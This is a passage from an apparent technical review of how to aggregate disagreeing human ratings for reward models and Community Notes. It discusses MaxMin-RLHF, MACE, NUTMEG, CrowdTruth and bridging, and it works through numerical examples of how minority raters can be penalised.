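The cutoffs used by Zhang and colleagues also help fix the scale of the scores. A strong preference always means a difference of at least 1.5, so multiplying every score by ten would change the predicted number of strong preferences. This may help explain why their version did better than the one that learned only from wins.

Anchor labels raised RewardBench accuracy for the MultiPref model from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which AI model supplied them (a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek judges). The ordinary reward models in the comparison didn't have these labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists a Skywork model with a RewardBench score of 93.8%, so some of the gain could come from imitating a stronger model. On PPE-P, the version trained with one DeepSeek judge's labels scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for plain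 soft labels.

It is also unclear what the spread represents with these anchors. Each answer got a single AI score, which contains no disagreement between people, so the predicted spread may partly reflect how hard the AI's score is to predict. The mathematics would work equally well with human labels, and the spread would have a much clearer meaning if several people judged whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

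Even with a perfect measure of spread, developers still have to decide how to use it. When choosing the best of several answers, Fang and colleagues got better results when they scored each answer by a low percentile of its predicted distribution. At the 10th percentile, an answer with a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1.9, while one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 2.6. This protects users from answers they would hate, but it also penalizes answers that a minority would love.

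### Separate rewards for separate camps

If the groups of raters who disagree are known, a developer can train a reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) does this and then trains a single chat model to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose on the pet question, 70% of users value the refusal at 1 and the list of methods at 0, and the other 30% value them the reverse. If we ignore the penalty, the chat model should give each answer half the time, so that both groups get 0.5. This protects the minority, but average satisfaction is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for a model that always refuses.

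The result also depends on comparing the two camps' scores, but preference votes determine only the gaps between scores within each camp. Raising all of the larger camp's scores by 1 point doesn't change those gaps, yet the smaller camp is then never better off than the larger one, and under the rule the chat model gives the list every time. A developer therefore has to put the camps on a common scale, for instance by giving each camp's favorite answer a score of 1. Choosing that scale is a decision about fairness that can't be settled from the votes.

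Someone also has to decide how to group the raters. Demographic labels are easy to collect, but Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement on toxicity within groups. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A separate reward model for each demographic group would therefore still average over a lot of disagreement.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and others proposed in 2024, infers a rater's tastes from a few of their earlier choices and adjusts the reward to match, without sorting raters into fixed groups. This suits a chat model that can adapt to each user, but it requires several judgments from every person. If the model must give everyone the same answer, the developer still has to combine the different rewards.

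Jury learning, introduced by Gordon and others in 2022, makes that decision explicit. A model predicts how each rater would judge an item, and the developer chooses which kinds of people sit on an imaginary jury whose combined verdict is used. Ali and colleagues cite it as evidence that modeling individual raters helps recover minority views that majority voting loses. But it doesn't guarantee minorities any influence. If the jury has the same 70/30 split as the raters and decides by majority, the outcome on the pet question will usually be the same as before.

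*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) found little benefit from protecting the worst-off group. The experiment treated each country in the Pew Research Center's international surveys as a group and trained a small Google model to predict or rank the groups' answers. For each question, it combined the countries' rewards using the average, the minimum, the maximum or a new adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly.

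When the researchers rewarded the model for predicting the share of people who would choose each option, the choice of rule made little difference. In one version, the distance between the model's prediction and the worst-served country's answers was 0.06 under the average, minimum and adaptive rules and 0.07 under the maximum (lower is better). In a version where the model ranked the options, the worst-served country scored 0.47 with averaging, 0.45 with the adaptive rule and 0.44 with the minimum (higher is better). In the paper's text, the researchers say the adaptive rule did best for the worst-served group in this version, but the 0.61 they give is the average across groups in their own table.

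This doesn't refute *MaxMin-RLHF*, because taking the minimum for each question differs from maximizing the average reward of one disadvantaged group. Srewa and colleagues also acknowledge that their survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy all the groups at once. Protecting the worst-off group should matter more when the same group keeps losing.

### Simulated camps and real raters

Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on pluralistic reward models, including *MaxMin-RLHF* and variational preference learning, relied on simulated disagreement, in which the researchers decided what groups would disagree about and how often. For example, one group might always prefer short answers and another long ones.

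In a simulation, the researchers know each camp's true preferences, so they can check whether a method recovers them. But simulated camps can be far tidier than real ones. Real raters misread questions, change their minds and belong to different minorities on different topics, so a method that separates two simulated camps perfectly may not find such clear groups in MultiPref.

| Source | Where the disagreement comes from | What the experiment measured |
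|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Real raters of chat answers | Toxicity and emotional awareness, scored by GPT-4o-mini |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real raters of chat answers | Agreement with raters and detection of contested comparisons |
| Fang and colleagues | Mostly real raters, with anchor labels from AI models | Benchmark accuracy, calibration and scores from another reward model |
| *RA-DPO* | Real raters of social media posts | Agreement with one label per post |
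| *MaxMin-RLHF* | Simulated camps | Rewards for the camps |
| Srewa and colleagues | Real survey answers, combined by country and predicted by a model | Match with each country's predicted answers |

The researchers who ran experiments with real raters never went back to ask the outvoted raters whether they preferred the new model's answers. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total, so inviting some back to compare the models trained under the different rules would not have been very expensive.

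## Scoring raters without penalising a minority camp

A developer who can't ask outvoted raters what they meant still has to decide how much to trust each rater. One option is to estimate every rater's competence from the ratings and give competent raters more influence, as *RE-PO* did with MultiPref. Most methods of this kind descend from a 1979 paper on medical records, and most keep its assumption that each item has one true label.

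### Estimating competence without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The problem is circular. If we knew the correct labels, we could grade the raters, and if we knew which raters to trust, we could work out the labels. Their solution is to alternate between the two:

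1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Calculate how often each rater gives each answer to items with each apparent label. This produces an error matrix for every rater.
3. Use these matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give a modern statement of the model. For an item with a set of ratings, the third step amounts to

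P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …

Here π_k is how common label k is, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that rater j answers y_j when the true label is k.

The error matrix can represent a biased rater as well as a careless one. If a dentist often calls healthy teeth decayed but never misses real decay, the model treats that dentist's "healthy" labels as strong evidence and "decayed" labels as weak evidence. The matrix helps less with preference data, where the labels are usually "first answer" and "second answer" and the order is arbitrary. A rater who likes short answers doesn't favor either label, so the matrix shows only that the rater is often wrong.

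*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) simplified the model. MACE gives each rater a single competence value, the probability that they are trying on any given item. It assumes that a rater gives the true label whenever they try, and otherwise follows a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always clicking the first option. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but a simple model is less likely to pick up coincidental patterns.

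MACE was tested on three language tasks with expert-supplied answers. The competence values from its best version correlated with raters' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for average agreement with other raters. On one task, deciding whether one text follows from another, it recovered 93% of the expert labels, compared with 90% for majority voting. So the approach works well when there is a correct label to recover.

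### How consistent dissent becomes incompetence

The careful minority rater from the earlier worked example matches the majority camp's label on 68% of comparisons. If MACE takes the majority camp's labels as the true ones, it treats the other 32% as a lack of effort. With two equally common labels, and ignoring MACE's starting assumptions about competence, the rater's estimated competence is 0.36, as if they had guessed on 64% of comparisons. An equally careful rater from the majority camp, who matches the label 95% of the time, gets 0.90.

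These estimates affect the labels. In a Dawid-Skene model with symmetric errors, a vote from a rater with an estimated accuracy of 95% multiplies the odds of an answer by 19 (0.95/0.05), while a vote from one at 68% multiplies them by about 2.1. Suppose three careful minority raters, each estimated at 68%, disagree with one careful majority rater, estimated at 95%, on a contested comparison. The model favors the lone rater's answer by about two to one (19/2.125³), although the minority's answer would win a simple vote three to one. Weighting by estimated accuracy can therefore be harder on a minority than majority voting, because the minority can lose even on comparisons where most of the raters belong to it.

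Other methods model competence by adding a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that this reduces all differences between raters to one number that stays the same in every context. A rater who reads code carefully and has unusual taste in poetry gets the same reliability score for both.

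### Tests against known spammers

In real data, filters based on rating behavior remove many of the wrong people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE, average Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth on two datasets in which separate quality checks had already identified spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork.

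The researchers removed the lowest-scoring raters and counted how many people each method classified correctly. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method did better than removing nobody, at any cutoff. Removing a spammer raises this count by as much as removing a genuine rater lowers it, so at least half of those removed must have been genuine. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, but CrowdTruth soon did worse.

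Most spammers gave answers that resembled everyone else's. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, but many filters look for erratic answers. If most items deserve a "no", someone who always clicks "no" will often agree with the majority, and may do so more often than a careful dissenter.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters by these methods, because larger cuts moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average. The Mechanical Turk survey is a harsh test because it asked for personal opinions, which nobody would expect to match, though choosing between two chat answers is also partly a matter of opinion.

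### Competence weighting on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a Dawid-Skene model to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They assumed that each comparison has a "latent true preference", which can favour either answer or be a tie. They dropped the comparisons that the model labelled as ties, and gave the rest more weight in training if reliable raters agreed. Their formula gives a three-to-one vote among equally reliable raters a weight of 0.59 and a unanimous vote a weight of 0.88.

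This usually raised benchmark scores. For a Llama model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The same change lowered a Qwen model's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult comparisons. The share labeled as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, and simply removing the comparisons in which raters were least confident raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%.

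Huang and colleagues say that the latent preference is a statistical summary, not necessarily the one objectively correct answer. But a rater's reliability score measures how well they match that summary, so raters who consistently hold a minority view would score badly. As with *RE-PO*, AI judges scored the gains, so the gains can't show whether the raters who lost influence were careless.

There are other reasons to read the scores cautiously. The MultiPref raters with the lowest reliability had mostly judged only a few comparisons, too few to estimate their competence. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. They found consistent differences between positions, but one position may combine many people, so its score doesn't describe anyone's competence.

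### One true label per camp

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep most of MACE but let different groups of raters have different true labels. Their model assumes that ratings arise as follows:

1. Each item has one true label for each camp. On the pet question, the true label might be "refusal" for one camp and "list of methods" for the other.
2. Each rater belongs to one camp and has a competence value, the probability that they try on any given item.
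3. A rater who tries gives their own camp's true label.
4. A rater who doesn't try gives a random label, drawn according to personal habit, which may be right by chance.

Fitting the model finds the camp labels and competence values that best explain the ratings. A rater who disagrees with most people can then still get a high score if they agree with their own camp.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, whose true opinions they knew. They created 150 raters, put about 80% in one camp and 20% in the other, and had them label 500 items, choosing between two options. Each item got five labels, so the average rater judged about 17. The researchers varied how many items divided the camps, from none to all, and how often raters guessed, from never to 25% of the time on average.

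NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the camps disagreed more, majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models recovered fewer of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them without losing accuracy for the majority. However, it overestimated disagreement when the camps rarely disagreed, so a low estimate is not good evidence that camps exist.

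A second simulation varied the size of the smaller camp and the number of labels per item. Raters guessed 10% of the time, and the camps disagreed on 20% of items. The table shows how often NUTMEG recovered the smaller camp's true label:

| Labels per item | 10% camp | 20% camp | 30% camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

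NUTMEG needed five labels per item to reach 92% accuracy for a camp of 30%, and would need more than 15 for a camp of 10%. Because the camps agreed on 80% of items, a developer who assumed that the 10% camp shared everyone else's view would have been right about 80% of the time. NUTMEG needed nine labels per item to beat that.

Most items get too few ratings from members of a small camp. If a camp makes up 10% of the rater pool, five randomly chosen raters include none of its members 59% of the time, and two or more only 8% of the time. Without a second member's rating, it is hard to distinguish the camp's view from one person's mistake. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend making sure that each group rates enough items, rather than only collecting more ratings overall.

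### NUTMEG on real ratings

For the test on real data, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known age, gender, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They grouped the raters by one of these traits at a time and ran NUTMEG separately on each grouping. They then trained a model to predict each group's labels and compared its predictions with the ratings of people who hadn't contributed to the training data.

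Training on NUTMEG's labels gave significantly better predictions of politeness than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the original ratings, except when the groups were racial. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think this is because the demographic groups didn't differ systematically in how they rated offensiveness. Some texts were ambiguous, such as "What a gem!", which could be sincere or sarcastic, and ratings of others depended on whether the rater minded swearing.

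The politeness result doesn't quite isolate the benefit of estimating competence. The model trained on NUTMEG's labels made a separate prediction for each group, while the models trained on majority votes and MACE's labels made a single prediction for everybody. A model trained on each group's majority vote would have been a useful comparison, because it would also make separate predictions but wouldn't use competence scores.

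### What if the camps are wrong?

NUTMEG requires each rater's camp as an input. Demographics are the easiest way to assign camps, but they predicted little of the variation between raters in *PluriHarms*. Suppose a developer divides raters by gender when the real division is between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. If 20% of each gender likes short answers, NUTMEG will repeat MACE's mistake within each gender and give those raters low competence scores because they disagree with the majority.

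A developer could instead group raters by how they rate. NUTMEG allows this, but Ivey and colleagues haven't tested it. One risk is that people who always click the first answer agree with each other perfectly, so they could form their own camp and appear highly competent. NUTMEG also puts each person in the same camp on every item, even if they are in the minority on length and the majority on refusals.

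The simulations avoid all these problems because the simulated raters follow the model's assumptions. There are two camps, every rater's membership is known, members of a camp differ only when they guess, and guesses are random. This setup favors NUTMEG over MACE by design, and a developer can't infer from the 0.81 correlation how accurate the scores would be for real raters.

### CrowdTruth and ambiguous items

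Some measures don't assume a true label. CrowdTruth scores raters, items and labels together, to avoid marking raters down for vague items or treating items as vague because of bad raters. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) defines a rater's quality as their average agreement with each of the other raters, multiplied by their agreement with everyone else's combined answer. Both agreement scores give less weight to items on which raters disagree.

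This protects raters on evenly divided items more than it protects a small minority. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 raters, 19 of whom choose the same label. Because the item looks clear, the remaining rater's quality score falls a lot, whereas each rater's score falls less when the raters split evenly across many labels.

The discount does little to help a stable camp of 20%. Suppose 20 raters who never make mistakes judge every comparison, and 16 of them disagree with the other four on 30% of comparisons. Applying the formulas once, with all raters weighted equally, gives a quality of 0.95 for the larger camp and 0.67 for the smaller one. Further rounds would give the smaller camp less weight. Fleisig and colleagues found that CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinions fastest among the methods they tested.

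Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between pairs of raters can help identify "communities of thought". This is a better use of the same data than averaging each rater's agreement with everyone else, which hides who agrees with whom.

### Agreement within and between groups

The worked example shows why the pattern matters. These are the rates at which different pairs of raters would choose the same answer:

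| Pair of raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two careful majority raters | 90.5% |
| A careful minority rater and a careful majority rater | 66.2% |
| A majority-camp guesser and a careful majority rater | 66.2% |
| Two careful minority raters | 90.5% |
| Two majority-camp guessers | 56.5% |

Before removing low-scoring raters, an auditor can check whether they agree with each other. Minority raters do, while guessers (who here guess on 60% of comparisons) don't. Raters who share a lazy habit also agree with each other, so the auditor needs attention checks to catch them.

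*GRASP* (2023) turns this idea into a set of measures, including the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared perspective. In one of its analyses, the ratio was 1.07 for raters aged 18 to 30 and 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50, and both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The older raters agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so treating them as a camp would have been a mistake. A developer could calculate this ratio before using demographic groups in NUTMEG.

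*GRASP* applied its measures to DICES-350, which is close to preference data because it concerns chatbot safety. But there seems to be no published test of *GRASP*'s measures, CrowdTruth or NUTMEG on choices between two chat answers. Researchers have mainly tried competence weighting and ordinary agreement statistics on such data.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) shows that similar agreement statistics can hide disagreement about different items. In the study, 33 computer science students judged 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, with two students per comparison. The students scored each answer separately and, at another time, chose between the two answers directly. Agreement on which answer was better was almost the same in both formats (kappa 0.38 and 0.40), but the most contested items overlapped by only about a quarter.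 An audit should therefore use the format that produced the training data.

Each student's preferences in the two formats matched with a kappa of 0.50, not much higher than the agreement between different students. Either the students had few stable differences of taste, or changing the format changed what they were judging. With only two students per comparison, it is also impossible to tell which one held the minority view.

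### What an audit needs

All the methods that score raters need the individual ratings. Pullin and colleagues describe a suitable format, with one row for each rating that records the item, the rater and the answer. It can also hold repeated ratings by the same person. Few preference datasets offer this much:

| Dataset | What it records | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four ratings per comparison, with rater identities | Estimate competence and compare agreement within and between groups |
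| HelpSteer2 | Individual ratings, without rater identities | Find contested comparisons, but not follow a rater across them |
| HH-RLHF | Mostly one label per comparison | Look for labels that contradict a reward model |
| SHP | Net vote totals | None of these |

Raters also have to judge some of the same comparisons. MultiPref's 227 raters judged about 184 comparisons each, but if the assignments had been random, two given raters would have had only two or three in common, far too few to tell whether they belong to the same camp. This is less of a problem if the auditor already has a group in mind, because a group of 45 raters contains 990 pairs, which would share about 2,400 judgments in total. To discover unknown camps, a developer could have every rater judge the same few dozen contested comparisons.

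Developers should also keep a copy of the ratings they remove and record the reason. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that were available and included both several raters per item and responses from known spammers. Some researchers had lost the responses they removed, so no one can check whether those responses came from spammers or dissenters.

None of this requires publishing raters' names. A random code for each rater is enough to estimate competence or group raters by their ratings. Only comparisons between demographic groups need personal information.

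## Requiring agreement across camps: Community Notes

Instead of scoring raters, a system can keep a viewpoint from passing as a judgment of quality by giving the most credit to items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers call this bridging. Its largest deployment is Community Notes, the program of user-written fact-checks on X (formerly Twitter) that began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaming Consensus* that Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems.

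### How the model separates quality from viewpoint

The algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*, predicts each rating as follows:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u compared with other raters.
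- i_n is the intercept of note n, meaning how helpful raters find it beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain.
- f_u is the rater's position on an axis of disagreement, and f_n (the note's factor) is the note's position. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar positions. It receives no information about the raters' politics.

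Suppose eight raters belong to one camp (f = +1) and two to another (f = −1). To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits μ, leniency and the penalties the real system puts on large values.

| Note | Camp of eight | Camp of two | Total approval | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 approve | 0 of 2 approve | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 of 8 approve | 2 of 2 approve | 80% | 0.875 | −0.125 |

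For note A, the intercept plus the factor must equal 1 (the larger camp's approval), and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0 (the smaller camp's), so the intercept and the factor are both 0.5. For note B, the sum must be 0.75 and the difference 1.

Selvam and colleagues describe this step as fitting a line to the ratings, with the raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The factor is the line's slope and the intercept is its height at zero, so the intercept estimates how a rater midway between the camps would rate the note. Here it equals the average of the two camps' approval rates, so a camp of two raters counts as much as a camp of eight. The notes get the same result in a simple vote, but publication depends on the intercept, which is much higher for B.

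The camps get equal weight only because zero lies midway between them. Moving every rater's position by the same amount, and adjusting the intercepts to match, leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged. If zero were at the average rater instead, the larger camp would sit at 0.4 and the smaller one at −1.6, and both notes would get an intercept of 0.8, equal to their total approval. In the real system, the penalties determine where zero falls. A developer who uses the method with a lopsided group of raters should check that it hasn't turned back into an ordinary average.

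Those penalties are five times as heavy on intercepts as on positions, so the model explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it credits the note. A note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between "needs more ratings". (The intercepts in the table aren't comparable with these thresholds, because the example leaves out μ and the penalties.)

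### The test against a simple vote

Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm on 15,368 notes and about 160,000 ratings from the first 45 weeks of the pilot. They compared it with Birdwatch's earlier rule of recommending notes when at least 84% of their ratings were "helpful". In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users from outside the program. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet, with or without a note, and said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Others judged whether the note was helpful.

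| Result | Notes chosen by the 84% rule | Notes chosen by bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 71% (± 3) | 75% (± 6) |
| Independents who found the notes helpful | 41% (± 5) | 51% (± 9) |
| Republicans who found the notes helpful | 35% (± 6) | 47% (± 12) |
| Fall in agreement with the tweet | 22% | 41% |

Bridging did better on every measure, with the largest gain among Republicans, who liked the notes least. But the margins of error for Republicans are wide enough that chance could explain their 12-point gain. The researchers also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

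They tested the chosen algorithm again in April 2022, in a survey of 15,935 people. Its notes reduced agreement with the tweets by 26%, and 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans found them helpful. The effect may be smaller partly because this survey used a lower threshold, including notes with intercepts down to 0.3. The survey didn't compare the algorithm with the 84% rule, so it can't confirm that bridging chooses better notes than voting. A later randomized test on Twitter can't confirm this either, because it compared showing published notes with showing none. In that test, people who saw the notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

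Approval from both sides doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The April survey started from 103 high-scoring notes, and the researchers removed three for factual errors on matters of broad public interest.

### A second axis of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because their dataset was small and a second axis added little. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes, add that extra axes might pick up differences in writing style, tone or humor instead of ideology.

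Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one axis is still enough. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, and gave every rater and note a position on two axes. The first axis separates left from right, and immigration and elections divide raters strongly along it. Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, while notes about immigration are near its middle. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Two raters who share a political position can still differ in how much they trust these.

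A model with more axes always fits the data it was trained on better, so the researchers tested it on held-out ratings. On a smaller, later release of the data, the typical error fell from 0.377 with no axis to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third axis barely helped (0.289). When they shuffled the ratings at random, two axes predicted no better than none.

They then estimated raters' positions without notes about COVID or Ukraine, and used those positions to predict how the same people rated notes on these two topics. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first did, which is good evidence of a stable viewpoint that carries over across topics. The label "trust in institutions" is less secure, because the second axis in this test correlated equally weakly with both axes of the main analysis (absolute correlations of 0.26). Differences between regions and languages also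 explain about 7% of raters' positions on the second axis.

Andreou and Sirivianos examined how this disagreement relates to publication among the fifth of notes that divided raters least along political lines. Of those with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes far from the middle get fewer ratings. Without it, the published share falls from 45.8% of the notes nearest the middle to 2.7% of those furthest from it.

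These notes had low intercepts in the two-axis model too, so adding a second axis to X's model would still leave them unpublished under the same publication rule. Some may simply be less helpful. But the one-axis model doesn't capture the support they get from raters at one end of the second axis. It represents such a note as slightly less appealing to everybody, much as a single reward score doesn't distinguish disagreement from indifference.

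If X added the axis, it would have to choose between requiring agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it across either one, which would be more permissive.

### When one camp rejects a sound note

Note A in the worked example might be a partisan jab that the larger camp enjoyed, or an accurate correction that the other two raters reject because it embarrasses their side. The ratings and the intercept of 0.5 are the same in both cases. Bridging prevents a note from being rated high quality on one camp's approval alone, but it can also mark down an accurate note because one camp dislikes it.

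Wojcik and colleagues recognized this risk and warned that in an extreme case the system might work well only on trivial topics, although they had seen it produce good notes on contentious political and health questions. Andreou and Sirivianos report that publication rates were, as expected, lower for divisive topics. X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud, 9% of those about COVID and vaccines, and 6 to 7% of those about elections, immigration, and Israel and Gaza. These rates don't measure how many sound notes X left out, because notes on divisive topics may also be worse. Authors tend to write for their own side, and 71% of notes fall in the author's own camp.

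There is a good argument for accepting the drawback when the goal is to correct misinformation. In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) imagine a false claim that one group is inclined to believe and another to disbelieve. A reply that only the believers like probably doesn't correct the claim, while one that only the disbelievers like may be accurate but won't change any believer's mind. They conclude that a correction works in a polarized setting only if both groups approve of it.

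That argument is weaker for a chat model. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs a correct answer, even if it would not persuade people who distrust health agencies. Bridging works better for the question about disciplining pets, where much of the disagreement is about values and tone. A developer would therefore have to decide which questions have an answer that no camp should be able to veto.

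### Missing ratings

Sound notes can also remain unpublished because too few people rate them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025. The average delay in those figures was 26 hours, and by then most people who will see a post have already seen it.

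The researchers also ran the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, it failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it failed to publish roughly 30 to 40% of them in the most favorable case, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. All the simulated raters were honest. The researchers changed some other settings between the experiments, but the contrast suggests that missing ratings cause many of the errors.

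Gaps are especially likely when the group of raters is small. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. The rule itself therefore doesn't seem to disadvantage Greek notes, but too few people rate them.

### Manipulation and pressure on raters

A rule that requires approval from both sides gives each side a way to block notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group making up about 20% of raters could block all the helpful notes with a particular slant without affecting other notes. In some polarized populations, 5% was nearly enough.

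Manipulation can also get lower-quality notes published. Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of them over the publication threshold. This applies only to the core model, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, requires several "helpful" ratings from each side, and recalculates scores from ratings that it asked contributors to give. Using requested ratings makes it harder for a group to choose which notes to target. Looking for similar patterns could flag sincere raters, because members of the same camp also rate alike.

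Community Notes also filters raters by agreement. After a first calculation, the algorithm described by Wojcik and colleagues drops anyone whose early ratings match the provisional "helpful" and "not helpful" labels less than 66% of the time, then runs again. This filter and another based on the notes raters had written themselves removed about half of the raters in the pilot.

The test should penalize a political minority less than a comparison with the majority vote would, because notes that divide the two camps usually get neither label and so don't count. But it could still remove people who dissent on something other than the main political divide, such as those who distrust official sources and reject notes that both camps like. Truong and colleagues found that the filter caught its intended targets, raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes, only while they were rare. It failed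 once they made up about 12% of the pool, because their ratings had begun to shift the labels.

Raters who know about such a test have a reason to guess what others will say. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper in which Alimohammadi and others argue that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters toward the majority view. Its proposed remedy is to weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement. For matters of opinion, one way to measure reliability would be to ask raters the same question twice.

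### Has anyone tried bridging on preference data?

No published trial seems to have applied a bridging rule to ordinary preference data, trained a reward model on the result and compared that model with one trained on majority labels. The closest work concerns Community Notes itself.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training a reward model to predict how different types of people would rate a note. The developer would calculate the note's intercept from the predicted ratings and use it as the reward for a model that writes notes. This would apply bridging to language model training, but the paper suggests it as a research direction and doesn't report a trial.

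*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a version of the chat model Grok that X trained to write notes, and a filter model trained to predict whether a note is likely to reach "helpful" status. Since that status depends on bridging, the filter learns something close to a bridging score.

Language models can write notes with broad appeal. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters on X found AI-written notes helpful more often than human-written ones. The advantage was largest among raters in the political middle and smallest among those on the right. Testing whether training on a bridging signal adds to this appeal would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on that signal and the other on total approval.

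*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) is less closely related, because it aims for fairness between groups rather than a score that an answer can earn only if every group approves. It learns traits that several groups of raters have in common and uses them to estimate rewards when some groups supply little data. It reports better results than *MaxMin-RLHF* in almost all its experiments.

### Do answers with broad approval exist?

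Bridging is of little use unless some answers to a divisive question please both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this with 7,434 Americans and 1,600 AI-written answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

Every issue had at least one answer with high approval on both sides. Most often, the answers that did best gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the tradeoffs. The two sides' approval of these balanced answers differed by less than 5 percentage points on average. Participants liked them only slightly less than answers that argued for their own side, by an average of under 10 points.

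These results are encouraging for bridging, but the researchers chose questions about values rather than facts. Giving each side a paragraph is reasonable when the question is about gun control, but it is a poor way to answer whether vaccines cause autism. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the ratings.

### What a trial would need

Community Notes rates one note at a time, while most preference data consists of choices between two answers. One way to adapt the model is to add a viewpoint term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

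P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(q_A − q_B) + f_u × (v_A − v_B)]))

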